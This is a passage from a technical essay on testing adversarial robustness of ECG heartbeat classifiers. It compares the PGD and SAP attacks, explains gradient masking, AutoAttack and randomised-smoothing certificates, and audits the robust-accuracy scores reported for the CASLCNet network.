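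PGD's failure can be much worse than a comparison at equal budgets suggests. Against the MLP that Ma trained at 0.2, SAP with a budget of 0.01 reduced accuracy to 42.0%, while PGD with a budget of 0.1 and 100 steps reduced it only to 51.0%. PGD must have missed a successful perturbation on at least 9% of the beats, since its budget allowed every change SAP made. A second clipping step could in principle have ruled out some of those changes, but the version of PGD that Ma describes limits only the distance from the original recording.

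PGD's own results also suggest that it can get stuck. Worst-case accuracy on a fixed set of recordings can't rise with the budget, because a larger budget includes every perturbation in a smaller one. Yet on Ma's validation beats, an MLP trained at 0.25 scored 44.6% under PGD at 0.03 and 45.6% at 0.05. Another, trained at 0.2, stayed at about 48% as the budget went from 0.03 to 0.1, then fell to 8% at 0.2. PGD was probably stuck for most of the range from 0.03 to 0.1, since it would be odd for a network to have almost no additional weaknesses there and then so many by 0.2.

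So where SAP is the stronger attack, imperfect optimisation is the only explanation that ECG experiments already support directly. Ma suggests instead that adversarially trained networks resist only the type of attack they trained on. But these MLPs were less robust than that implies, because SAP found perturbations within the limits of the PGD attack they were trained to withstand.

The reason PGD got stuck is less certain. Ma trained on MIT-BIH with ten PGD steps per beat, and crossing a larger budget in ten steps requires larger steps. Training can lower a network's loss by removing its weaknesses or by distorting its gradients so that a short, coarse attack moves in the wrong direction. The second outcome, called gradient masking, would fit both the plateaus and the trouble with random noise.

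### How smoothing can help the search

SAP averages neighbouring gradients before taking their sign, which can lead it to a better perturbation. Take two neighbouring samples, a budget of 1, and the loss

$$L = (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + 0.1)^2 + 0.5(\delta_1 - \delta_2)$$

The gradients for the two samples start at +0.7 and −0.3. PGD moves the first sample up and the second down by equal amounts, so their sum stays at zero and the gradients never change. It ends at (1, −1) with a loss of 1.01, and more steps would not move it. If SAP's kernel is a plain average of the two samples, the averaged gradient is +0.2, so both samples go up. SAP ends at (1, 1), which is also within PGD's budget, with a loss of 4.41.

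A small difference between neighbouring samples sent PGD in the wrong direction here, because the large gain required moving both samples together. Starting PGD from a random point can also solve the problem. With small steps, about three in four random starts lead it to move both samples in the same direction.

Averaging also helps when gradients fluctuate. Suppose the useful gradient is +1 over a whole stretch of the ECG, and each sample has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 that changes whenever the signal does. The gradient at a single sample then has the right sign 63% of the time. Averaging with Han's kernels cuts the standard deviation to about 0.9 and raises that figure to 86%. Most of PGD's movement cancels out because steps with the wrong sign reverse steps with the right one. Taking more steps makes up for this here, since the errors then average out over steps instead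 of over neighbouring samples.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found a similar effect on photographs. They ran a momentum version of PGD on 1,000 images, with and without a filter that kept only the low-frequency part of the perturbation. The filtered attack was weaker on an ordinary network. On an adversarially trained network, it was stronger when the search was hard or short, such as a targeted attack with ten steps or an untargeted attack with one. With ten untargeted steps, the unfiltered attack succeeded consistently, and filtering no longer helped.

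To check whether slow patterns helped only by making the search space smaller, the team also tried keeping the same number of fast, medium or randomly chosen patterns. All of these did worse than the slow ones. The adversarially trained networks were roughly as vulnerable to slow perturbations as undefended ones. PGD had weaker results against them because it had trouble finding those perturbations.

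This broadly matches the ECG results, where PGD was stronger on undefended single networks and SAP was stronger on several adversarially trained ones. But the effect disappeared on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of frequencies in such small images. A MIT-BIH beat has only 187 samples, yet SAP's largest advantage over PGD at equal budgets was on those beats.

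It is also unclear why SAP was slightly stronger against the undefended CPSC2018 ensembles, which had no adversarial training. The attacks computed each step on only one of the three networks. If the networks respond more similarly to slow features than to fast ones, a smoothed step computed on one network would also work better against the other two. On images, however, Sharma's team found that slow perturbations did not transfer better between undefended networks. PGD may simply have needed more steps.

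### Unequal steps and starting points

An attack that computes more gradients has a better chance of finding an adversarial perturbation, whether or not it smooths the perturbation. The recipe of Han and colleagues gives SAP three times as many gradients as the PGD attack it starts from, so if SAP beats PGD under that recipe, the extra computation may be the reason. Extra computation can't explain why PGD beat SAP in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, because SAP was the attack with more gradients.

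Matching the number of steps may not make the comparison fair. If Ma's SAP still began with the 20 preliminary PGD steps in Han's recipe, it used 120 gradients to PGD's 100. The 20 extra steps can't plausibly explain a gap of 39 points, but the different starting point might. SAP would have started from a blurred PGD perturbation, some distance from the original recording. If the network's gradients are misleading near that recording, starting farther away may be enough to avoid the problem, as in the example with two samples. SAP's advantage would then have little to do with smoothing.

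Step size can also favour SAP at very small budgets, where Ma's steps may have been so coarse that PGD tried only the edges of the budget. SAP's underlying signal also jumps between the edges, but the blur turns it into a perturbation with many values in between, which PGD may never have tried. Coarse steps don't fully explain SAP's advantage, because on the CPSC2018 network trained at 0.1, SAP was still stronger at a budget of 0.1, where PGD could move from the original value to the edge in ten steps.

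### An experiment to separate the explanations

To separate the four explanations, a tester would need one undefended classifier and copies of it trained on PGD at several budgets. All attacks would use the same recordings, loss, limits, step size and random starts, and each would keep the best signal it found. The tester would run PGD and SAP for 20, 100 and 1,000 steps, then add three variations.

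The most informative variation is a hybrid that smooths the gradient before taking its sign, as SAP does, but adds the unsmoothed result to the ECG. Sharma and colleagues mention that a similar attack on images, with a Gaussian filter on the gradient, won a 2018 competition. The hybrid searches like SAP but is allowed the same full set of perturbations as PGD, so it helps separate the effect of a better search from that of a better set of perturbations. The other variations are PGD started from SAP's finished perturbation, and SAP with kernels whose duration is fixed in milliseconds, tested on copies of the same data at different sampling rates.

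| Result | What it would point to |
|---|---|
| PGD overtakes SAP as the number of steps grows | PGD had stopped too early |
| More steps don't help PGD, but random starts do | PGD was stuck near the original recording |
| The hybrid matches or beats SAP where plain PGD does not | Smoothed gradients improve the search |
| PGD's lead is larger on recordings with a low ρ | The classifier's use of fast features determines the gap |
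| ρ rises after PGD training, and PGD's lead shrinks | PGD training removes fast features |
| PGD's lead changes with the kernels' duration on the same classifier | Kernel duration matters |

If PGD starts from SAP's perturbation and keeps the best signal it finds, it can't do worse than SAP, so any lead it has is due to perturbations that SAP's kernels rule out or that SAP missed. Only that lead should be compared with ρ. The gap between ordinary PGD and SAP reflects both the limits smoothing puts on SAP and the failures of both searches, and these effects can cancel. On the CPSC2018 network trained at 0.01, for instance, PGD and SAP were about equal at small budgets. Training may have removed the fast features, or PGD may have missed about as many perturbations as smoothing ruled out.

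## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Robust accuracy counts a recording in the classifier's favour whenever the attack fails, even if a perturbation that works exists. Attacks often fail because of gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist within the budget but the classifier's gradients don't lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

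### Why gradients mislead an attack

The rounding of small gradients in very confident classifiers is one cause of masking. The gradient of cross-entropy for a recording with true label y is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

where the p are probabilities and the z are logits. Suppose the right logit is 12 higher than every other. Multiplying all logits by 10 changes no label, but the lead is now 120 and each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for the wrong classes and one for the right class, and every term vanishes. PGD then leaves the recording unchanged. So does SAP, because blurring a row of zeros gives zeros. The two attacks would agree perfectly, and both would be useless.

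Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a published image classifier's gradient was zero at almost every pixel. When they divided its logits by a constant, the same PGD attack caused far more errors.

Gradients also disappear when a classifier contains a step whose output jumps, such as rounding. One of the nine ICLR defences replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. With adversarial training, this classifier kept 80% accuracy under its designers' attack. Athalye's team used the real encoding to compute the label and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Under this attack, accuracy fell to 30%, lower than with adversarial training alone.

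If a classifier makes random choices, each gradient describes only one random draw. Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off units in the network, and is unrelated to the ECG attack also abbreviated SAP. Its designers tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step, along with fixing a numerical error, reduced the defended network's accuracy to zero.

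Masking can also arise in a network with none of these components, and Ma's adversarially trained MLPs may be an example. The tester can't detect this from the network's design and has to find it from the results.

### The budget curve

Most of the checks from Carlini and colleagues compare two attacks, one of which can make every change the other can. If the attack with more freedom causes fewer errors, its search has failed. They warn that a broken defence could still pass every check.

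The first check is that accuracy never rises as the perturbation budget grows. One of Ma's MLPs failed this check. A rise suggests that the attack's search got stuck, and a long flat stretch is a weaker sign of the same problem. The tester can remove any rise by starting each attack from the perturbation found at the previous budget, but should look at the uncorrected curve first, because the correction hides this evidence.

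The curve should also extend until accuracy is close to zero. On beats scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 can turn any beat into any other, so a perfect attack would leave no correct labels unless the classifier gives every input the same label. With a budget of 0.5, the attack can flatten every beat to a constant 0.5. The classifier can give that flat line only one label, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about turning photographs solid grey. A doctor would reject such an ECG, but these budgets only test the attack's search. An attack with no limit should always succeed, so the few failures of *ECGadv*'s unlimited attack were faults in the search.

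Next, the tester compares PGD with FGSM at the same budget. PGD could reach the signal that FGSM's single step produces, so it should cause at least as many errors. If it doesn't, plotting the loss after each step for a few recordings can show why. The loss should mostly rise. If it jumps up and down, the steps are probably too large. If it levels off below FGSM's loss, PGD is stuck.

### More steps, other step sizes and new starts

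To check that PGD has converged, Carlini and colleagues double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls further. On image classifiers, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough, although researchers have occasionally needed a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. ECG studies have mostly used between 10 and 100 steps, and the number of steps matters when testing defences trained on short attacks. *Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification* trained convolutional networks on ten-step PGD and concluded that those trained at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3 could not resist 100 steps.

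Even if doubling the number of steps doesn't change the result, the attack may still be too weak. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below what their own method reached. More steps don't help once the loss has leveled off, so the tester should also vary the step size. Among six versions of PGD they tried on 43 image classifiers, the one with momentum and a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget was most often the strongest.

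The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in those tests. With cross-entropy and a fixed step size, that version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8%, and an automatic step size lowered this to 54.0%. Keeping the fixed step size but maximising the difference between the largest wrong-class logit and the correct-class logit lowered accuracy to 50.4%. A tester with time for only one extra run should probably change the loss.

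The last check in this group is to repeat the attack from several random starting points. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more work well, but if the tenth start still causes the classifier to misclassify several recordings that it got right under the first nine, ten were not enough.

### Attacks that should do worse

A direct attack should cause at least as many errors as a transferred one, since an attacker with full access to the classifier could also make perturbations on a copy and transfer them. The direct attack on the defence that encoded pixels as ones and zeros failed this check in the designers' own results. It left accuracy at 80%, while perturbations transferred from another adversarially trained network reduced it to 67%. In Shao's experiments, the direct attacks on all the defended classifiers passed the check.

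Checking a defended network with a transferred attack is more reliable when the attack is stronger. Carlini and colleagues advise generating adversarial examples on a source network as similar as possible to the defended one, and choosing those that the source network misclassifies with high confidence. This rules out examples from the boundary attack.

Gradient-free attacks shouldn't beat PGD either. One of them, SPSA, estimates the gradient by changing all samples at once in a random pattern v of +1s and −1s and comparing the loss on either side:

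$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + cv) - L(x - cv)}{2c}\, v$$

SPSA averages many such estimates and then takes a step much as PGD does. On a classifier that rounds its input to the nearest 10, a c of 10 moves every sample to a different rounded value, so SPSA can measure a change in the loss where PGD has no gradient to follow. The attack takes a lot of computation because each estimate requires two passes through the network and gives little information about any single sample. Ma calls sampling attacks of this kind very time-consuming, but *Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification* used SPSA on the short MIT-BIH beats.

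SPSA estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at two nearby points. It can fail when the classifier's outputs are saturated, because the computed loss may be zero at both points. The boundary attack avoids this problem because it needs only the predicted label, though it takes many more queries. Randomized classifiers still defeat most gradient-free attacks, so if PGD outperforms those attacks on such a classifier, that is only weak evidence that PGD was strong enough.

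The crudest gradient-free attack is random noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per recording, which is practical for about a hundred recordings. If noise changes the classification of a recording when PGD could not, PGD has failed badly.

The tester should make all these comparisons recording by recording, since averages can hide failures. Suppose the classifier still labels 40 of 100 recordings correctly under PGD and 60 under SPSA. PGD looks much stronger, but if SPSA causes errors on eight of those 40, then PGD failed to find a successful perturbation for eight recordings where one existed.

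### SAP should not beat PGD

ECG classifiers allow one more comparison of this kind. Since SAP's perturbations lie inside PGD's budget, SAP should never turn a recording that PGD can't. Wiedeman and Wang and Ma both published results that fail this check. The check costs almost nothing for a team that already runs both attacks, and a failure points to a repair:

1. Give both attacks the same range limits and padding mask, and confirm that every finished SAP perturbation is within the budget.
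2. List the recordings that SAP turned and PGD did not.
3. If there are any, run PGD again on all recordings, starting from SAP's finished perturbations. Use small steps and keep the best signal found, including the starting one.
4. Count a recording as correct only if the classifier gets it right in every run.

For the MLP that Ma trained at 0.2, accuracy at a budget of 0.1 would fall from 51.0% under PGD to 11.7% or less. Small steps matter because a step of 2ε could immediately erase SAP's perturbation.

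This repair removes the contradiction between the two attacks, but it can't reveal perturbations that both missed. The tester therefore also uses the list from step 2 to improve PGD, first with a different loss and then with random starts, until PGD succeeds on those recordings without SAP's help. Passing the check does little to rule out problems caused by saturated outputs or rounding, since both attacks use the same gradients.

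### AutoAttack

Many of these checks depend on settings that the tester chooses, and a designer may stop tuning once a defence looks good. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to avoid this, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. **APGD on cross-entropy**, for 100 steps.
2. **APGD on a logit ratio**, for 100 steps toward each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. **FAB**, toward the same number of classes. It treats the boundary between the right class and the target as flat, moves to it, and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it.
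4. **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries. It changes random patches of the input and uses the classifier's scores but no gradients.

A recording counts as correct only if all four fail.

APGD begins with a step of 2ε, and each later step moves partly in the direction of the previous one. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the highest loss hasn't improved and the step size stayed the same over that period. After halving, it returns to the signal with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. In the ten-step version that Eriksson and colleagues used on ECGs, the first checkpoint would come after only three steps.

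The logit ratio is a loss that saturation can't affect:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 6, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class correct, the ratio is −3/5, or −0.6. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives −30/50, which is also −0.6. The ratio is positive exactly when the predicted class is wrong. The version that targets a particular class t has z_y − z_t in the numerator and uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in place of z₍₃₎ in the denominator.

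Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 image classifiers without random components. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the classifiers, all on small photographs.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
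|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Saturated outputs | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Activations that jump | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

In the first row, three gradient attacks give similar results and the gradient-free attack finds fewer errors, which is what a tester hopes to see. In the second, the cross-entropy attack finds hardly any errors. In the third, FAB finds none, and Square Attack finds more than every attack that uses gradients, which is the clearest sign of gradient masking.

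AutoAttack has become a standard test for image classifiers. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard covers more than 120 defences and lists each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it. That paper replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked set of attacks with an automatic search for a good combination. *Less is More*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, instead removes parts of AutoAttack to measure what each contributes. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, describe it as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues found cases where it missed weaknesses that a hand-designed attack could find.

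### What to change for an ECG

As of October 2026, no ECG study appears to have published results for the full AutoAttack. Eriksson's team used APGD, one of its components. AutoAttack needs several changes before it can run on ECGs.

Image attacks keep every value between 0 and 1. If a PhysioNet recording is left in its stored units, that limit would wipe out the heartbeat. The tester can remove the limit, or rescale the signal for the attack and undo the scaling inside the classifier. Rescaling also changes the attack's budget. If a range of −5,000 to 5,000 becomes 0 to 1, a budget of 10 becomes 0.001.

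The three common ECG datasets all have fewer than nine wrong labels, so the attack can target every one. The targeted ratio loss needs at least four classes, which is exactly how many PhysioNet has. A two-class AF detector can't use either the targeted or the untargeted version, and no replacement could stay unaffected by the scale of the logits. With two logits, a loss that doesn't change when both are shifted by a constant or rescaled depends only on which logit is larger, so its gradient is zero. The tester can instead use the plain logit difference and divide the logits by a constant if they saturate. A classifier that can assign several diagnoses at once needs a separate loss for each diagnosis.

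On an ECG, Square Attack's patches become stretches of time. A patch that covers 1% of a 32-by-32 image is about three pixels wide, but 1% of a 9,000-sample recording lasts 0.3 seconds, which is longer than a whole QRS complex. The shortest stretches should be only a few samples long, or the attack can't make fine changes.

**Padding and computed leads.** All four attacks need the same mask and lead constraints as PGD.

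AutoAttack doesn't restrict perturbations to smooth ones, so a tester who wants smooth perturbations has to add that restriction. The simplest way is to treat SAP's underlying signal θ as the input, starting from zero, and have the classifier blur θ and add it to the original recording before classifying the result. APGD and Square Attack can then search over θ without other changes, although the blurring will round the edges of any stretch of θ that Square Attack raises.

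### A network with no gradients

Yang, Yang and colleagues developed the sign-output network that Shao and colleagues call immune to white-box attacks, and describe it in *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series* (2020). The gradient of each unit is zero except where the output jumps, so ordinary training can't adjust the unit's weights. The team instead used a training method that needs no gradients.

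A classifier can be immune to PGD without being robust. For example, a unit that outputs +1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive and −1 otherwise will output +1 for the signal (1, 1), where the expression equals 0.5. Small changes to either sample don't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the signal. But lowering both samples by 0.3 brings the expression to −0.1 and flips the output. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, accuracy on this signal is therefore 100% under PGD but zero in the worst case. BPDA finds the perturbation in one step by replacing the gradient of the sign function with the gradient of x₁ + x₂ − 1.5.

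The main evidence for the network's robustness is that HopSkipJump, a black-box attack related to the boundary attack, fooled it only with visible perturbations. HopSkipJump moves to a point where the label changes, tries many small random changes there, and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class. Its result is better evidence than PGD's failure because it can at least make progress. But the size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one that works. The boundary of a network built from discontinuous functions may be so irregular that random changes give a poor estimate of the direction. The attack would then stop at a perturbation much larger than necessary.

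A fair test would run BPDA with several smooth substitutes for the sign function, as well as attacks transferred from ordinary networks. *Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks* covers 45 two-class image tasks and includes sign networks trained without gradients and others trained with an approximate gradient. Comparing the two can help separate the effect of the sign function's jumps from that of the training method. On ECGs, Shao and colleagues planned to test the sign network with SAP. SAP also needs gradients, so without modification it would leave every recording unchanged, and a perfect score would not show that the network is robust. Shao's team also notes that, even without an attack, the network is less accurate than ordinary networks on some data.

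### A lower bound from randomised smoothing

An attack's result is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, however many checks the attack passes. A lower bound requires proofs, called certificates. Certified accuracy is the share of recordings that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate covering every perturbation the attack is allowed to use. The two bounds can be very close. The most robust classifier of handwritten digits in Croce and Hein's tests had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its worst-case accuracy on those images is known to within 0.64 percentage points. Its designers trained it specifically to make the proof possible, as most such proofs require.

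Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies that *CPR* credits to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), works with almost any classifier. Each copy gets fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a probability p above one half under this noise, no perturbation can change the result as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The left side is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof works because a perturbation shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the distributions of noisy copies before and after it overlap so much that only a limited share of the votes can change.

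This measure of size makes the certificate weak against PGD's budget. Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies of a PhysioNet recording get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p is then at least 0.993, and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.46. With noise of σ = 20 units, the certificate covers perturbations up to a size of 49. A perturbation that changes all 9,000 samples by ε has a size of ε√9,000, or about 95ε, so the guaranteed budget is only about half a unit. To cover Han's budget of 10, σ would have to be about 385 units. At 1 microvolt per unit, that is nearly 0.4 millivolts, several times the height of a small P wave, and few classifiers could still recognise the rhythm through that much noise. The certificate is equally weak against SAP, because a smooth perturbation that stays at ε throughout is just as large.

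Even a large certificate has narrow limits. It applies to the vote, not the original classifier. As Carlini and colleagues point out, it proves nothing about recordings the tester didn't certify, such as those of the next patient. It guarantees that the label stays the same, even if the label is wrong. A time shift or a slowly drifting baseline can easily exceed the certified size without changing the diagnosis. The vote also takes a thousand passes through the network, compared with one for an ordinary classifier.

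A study that uses randomised smoothing has to report the perturbation size it certifies for its recordings. *CPR* lists the method as certified but gives no size. Its score for smoothing under SAP comes from an attack, so it can't serve as a lower bound on robustness.

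## A worked audit of one published robustness claim

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) reports robust scores under PGD of 91.03% on MIT-BIH and 83.01% on CPSC2018 for its network, CASLCNet. The paper puts CASLCNet more than 30 points ahead of earlier defences on CPSC2018. It also gives accuracy at every budget for PGD and SAP, so readers can check much of the claim. The MIT-BIH result holds up fairly well, although the score covers a smaller range of budgets than the text states. The CPSC2018 result does not hold up, because another attack in the paper found many perturbations that PGD missed.

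### The network

CASLCNet is a residual network, a convolutional network whose blocks add their input to their output, with two changes.

The first is channel-wise activation suppression (CAS), which acts in the last block. That block has 512 channels, each the output of one kernel. Attacked signals often activate channels that unaltered signals rarely activate, and CAS is meant to suppress those channels. The network averages each channel over time, and a small auxiliary classifier predicts a label from the 512 averages. The network then multiplies each channel by the auxiliary classifier's weight for that channel and label. If a channel has a weight of 0.9 for AF and 0.1 for normal rhythm, a prediction of "normal" reduces it to a tenth of its value. The network uses the weights for the true label during training and the weights for the predicted label during testing.

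The second change replaces the usual final layer with several layers of distance units. Instead of adding up weighted inputs, a distance unit compares its inputs x with stored values w and outputs the largest difference, plus a constant b:

$$u(x) = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b$$

With inputs of 2, 5 and 1 and stored values of 0, 1 and 0, the differences are 2, 4 and 1, so the output is the largest difference plus b, or 4 + b. If no input changes by more than 0.1, the output can't change by more than 0.1. The same input change could shift the output of an ordinary unit with 512 weights of 1 by 51.2. Functions whose output can't change by more than the largest input change are called 1-Lipschitz, and a stack of them is also 1-Lipschitz.

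The evidence for CASLCNet's robustness comes only from attacks. If the whole network were 1-Lipschitz, a perturbation of size ε could change each output by at most ε, so any recording whose correct label led by more than 2ε would provably keep that label. But the convolutional layers that compute the 512 features are not constrained this way, so they could turn a small change in the ECG into a large change in the features.

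### How the team trained and tested it

The training method is misclassification aware adversarial training (MART). Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced it for image classifiers in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They first trained a small network on PGD examples until it labelled 87% of the training images correctly. When they retrained it without attacking the 13% it had mislabelled, its robustness fell sharply. Leaving an equal number of correctly labelled images unattacked made little difference. This suggested that training should put more emphasis on images that a network gets wrong even without an attack.

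For a recording x and its attacked version x̂, the MART loss is

$$-\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(\hat{x})\right) + \lambda\,(1 - p_y(x))\; KL\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\right)$$

The first term is cross-entropy. The second penalises a high probability on any single wrong label. If the right label has a probability of 0.5, this term is 0.69 when one wrong label has the rest, but only 0.13 when four wrong labels share it equally. In the third term, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the network's probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives more weight to recordings whose right label had a low probability before the attack. It is 0.8 when that probability was 0.2, and 0.1 when it was 0.9.

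Chen and colleagues trained with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.1 on MIT-BIH and 0.01 on CPSC2018, with each step a tenth of the budget. MART alone had trouble converging on CPSC2018, so they added a squared-error term there. They tested with 100-step PGD and 100-step SAP, using Han's kernels for SAP, at budgets up to 0.3 on MIT-BIH and 0.1 on CPSC2018. They also tested with white noise, FGSM, the momentum attack MI-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They do not give the step size for PGD in the tests.

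### How the attack changes the conclusion on CPSC2018

The team trained CASLCNet and three standard architectures with and without MART. The table gives their summary scores in per cent.

| CPSC2018 | PGD, without MART | PGD, with MART | SAP, without MART | SAP, with MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASLCNet | 46.8 | 83.0 | 84.8 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet | 22.2 | 44.5 | 74.0 | 76.8 |
| VGG19 | 22.0 | 30.2 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
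| ResNet18 | 18.4 | 31.9 | 39.5 | 72.6 |

MART adds 36 points to CASLCNet's score under PGD but only about half a point under SAP. Someone who tested only with SAP would conclude that CASLCNet's robustness comes almost entirely from its architecture and that adversarial training is hardly worth the computing time. On ResNet18, MART adds more under SAP (33 points) than under PGD (13 points). When both networks are trained with MART, CASLCNet leads ResNet18 by 51 points under PGD but only 13 under SAP.

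The attack also changes which part of CASLCNet seems to matter. Adding only CAS to ResNet18 with MART raises the PGD score by 44 points, and adding only the distance units raises it by 18. Each addition raises the SAP score by about nine points.

The ranking of Jacobian and noise-to-signal regularisation even depends on the attack. Jacobian regularisation scores higher under PGD (48.9 compared with 47.0), while noise-to-signal regularisation scores higher under SAP (81.3 compared with 80.6). These gaps are too small to conclude much about either method, but one method would still rank above the other in a table that reported only one of the attacks.

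### Rebuilding the summary score

The score comes from Ma, who defines it as the square root of clean accuracy times average accuracy over the budgets:

$$ACC_{robust} = \sqrt{ACC_{clean} \times AUC_{\epsilon \le \epsilon_{max}}}$$

AUC is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, divided by the largest budget. The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, is enough to calculate it. For CASLCNet on MIT-BIH under PGD, it gives:

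| Budgets | Accuracy at each end | Average | Average × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 92.44, 92.18 | 92.31 | 0.923 |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 92.18, 91.19 | 91.69 | 1.834 |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 91.19, 90.39 | 90.79 | 1.816 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 90.39, 85.26 | 87.83 | 4.391 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 85.26, 53.28 | 69.27 | 6.927 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 53.28, 23.24 | 38.26 | 3.826 |

The first four rows add up to 8.964. Dividing by 0.1 gives an average of 89.64%, and the square root of 92.44% × 89.64% is 91.03%, the published score. All six rows add up to 19.717, and dividing by 0.3 gives an average of 65.72% and a score of 77.9%. So the published score covers budgets up to 0.1, although Chen and colleagues state a largest budget of 0.3. SAP's published score has the same problem, and falls from 91.90% to 89.3% with the stated range.

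The mistake is probably in the text, since 0.1 is also Ma's limit and the comparison with earlier networks needs the same range. The mistake doesn't favour CASLCNet in that comparison. Under PGD, CASLCNet leads noise-to-signal regularisation by 91.0 to 88.6 up to 0.1, and would lead by 77.9 to 72.8 up to 0.3.

The square root raises the MIT-BIH score from 82.9% to 91.03%. Multiplying by clean accuracy also helps any network that does well on unaltered signals. Under PGD at the stated limit of 0.3, CASLCNet classifies only 23.2% of beats correctly, so the 91.03% score is not the share of beats that survive the attack at that strength.

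The individual accuracies on MIT-BIH were measured on a test set in which the team had copied beats from the rarer classes until all five were equally large. The original test set has 18,118 normal beats and 162 fusion beats, so each original fusion beat counts as much as about 112 normal ones. Copying beats is a reasonable way to stop normal beats from dominating the result, but it means a few fusion beats can move the score noticeably.

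On CPSC2018, the trapezoid rule reproduces the 83.01% score with the stated limit of 0.1. The problem is the comparison with Ma, who stopped at 0.01 because larger perturbations became visible, whereas Chen and colleagues extended the range tenfold. Chen's scores for the two regularised networks match those calculated from Ma's published accuracies over the longer range.

| CPSC2018, PGD | Scored up to 0.01 | Scored up to 0.1 |
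|---|---|---|
| CASLCNet | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 79.7 | 47.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 78.6 | 48.9 |
| Adversarial training at 0.05 | 68.0 | 54.2 |

With the original limit, CASLCNet leads by about five points. With the new limit, it leads the better of the two regularised networks by 34 points, because 90% of the average now comes from budgets above 0.01. The ranking of the two regularisers reverses between the columns, even though the attack is the same. The last row is missing from the published comparison, although it would have been the strongest competitor over the longer range.

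### Warning signs on CPSC2018

The CPSC2018 test set has 450 recordings, 50 from each of nine classes, so the published percentages convert to whole recordings.

| Attack | Budget | Recordings right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 382 | 84.9% |
| White noise | 0.01 | 382 | 84.9% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 390 | 86.7% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 382 | 84.9% |
| SAP | 0.01 | 383 | 85.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.01 | 276 | 61.3% |
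| PGD | 0.1 | 336 | 74.7% |
| SAP | 0.1 | 389 | 86.4% |

A hundred steps of PGD did no more harm than random noise of the same size. FGSM and SAP each corrected more misclassifications than they caused, and accuracy under SAP rose from 84.9% to 86.4% as its budget grew. Chen and colleagues read these small changes as evidence that the network withstands the attacks, but attacks that search in the wrong direction would explain them at least as well.

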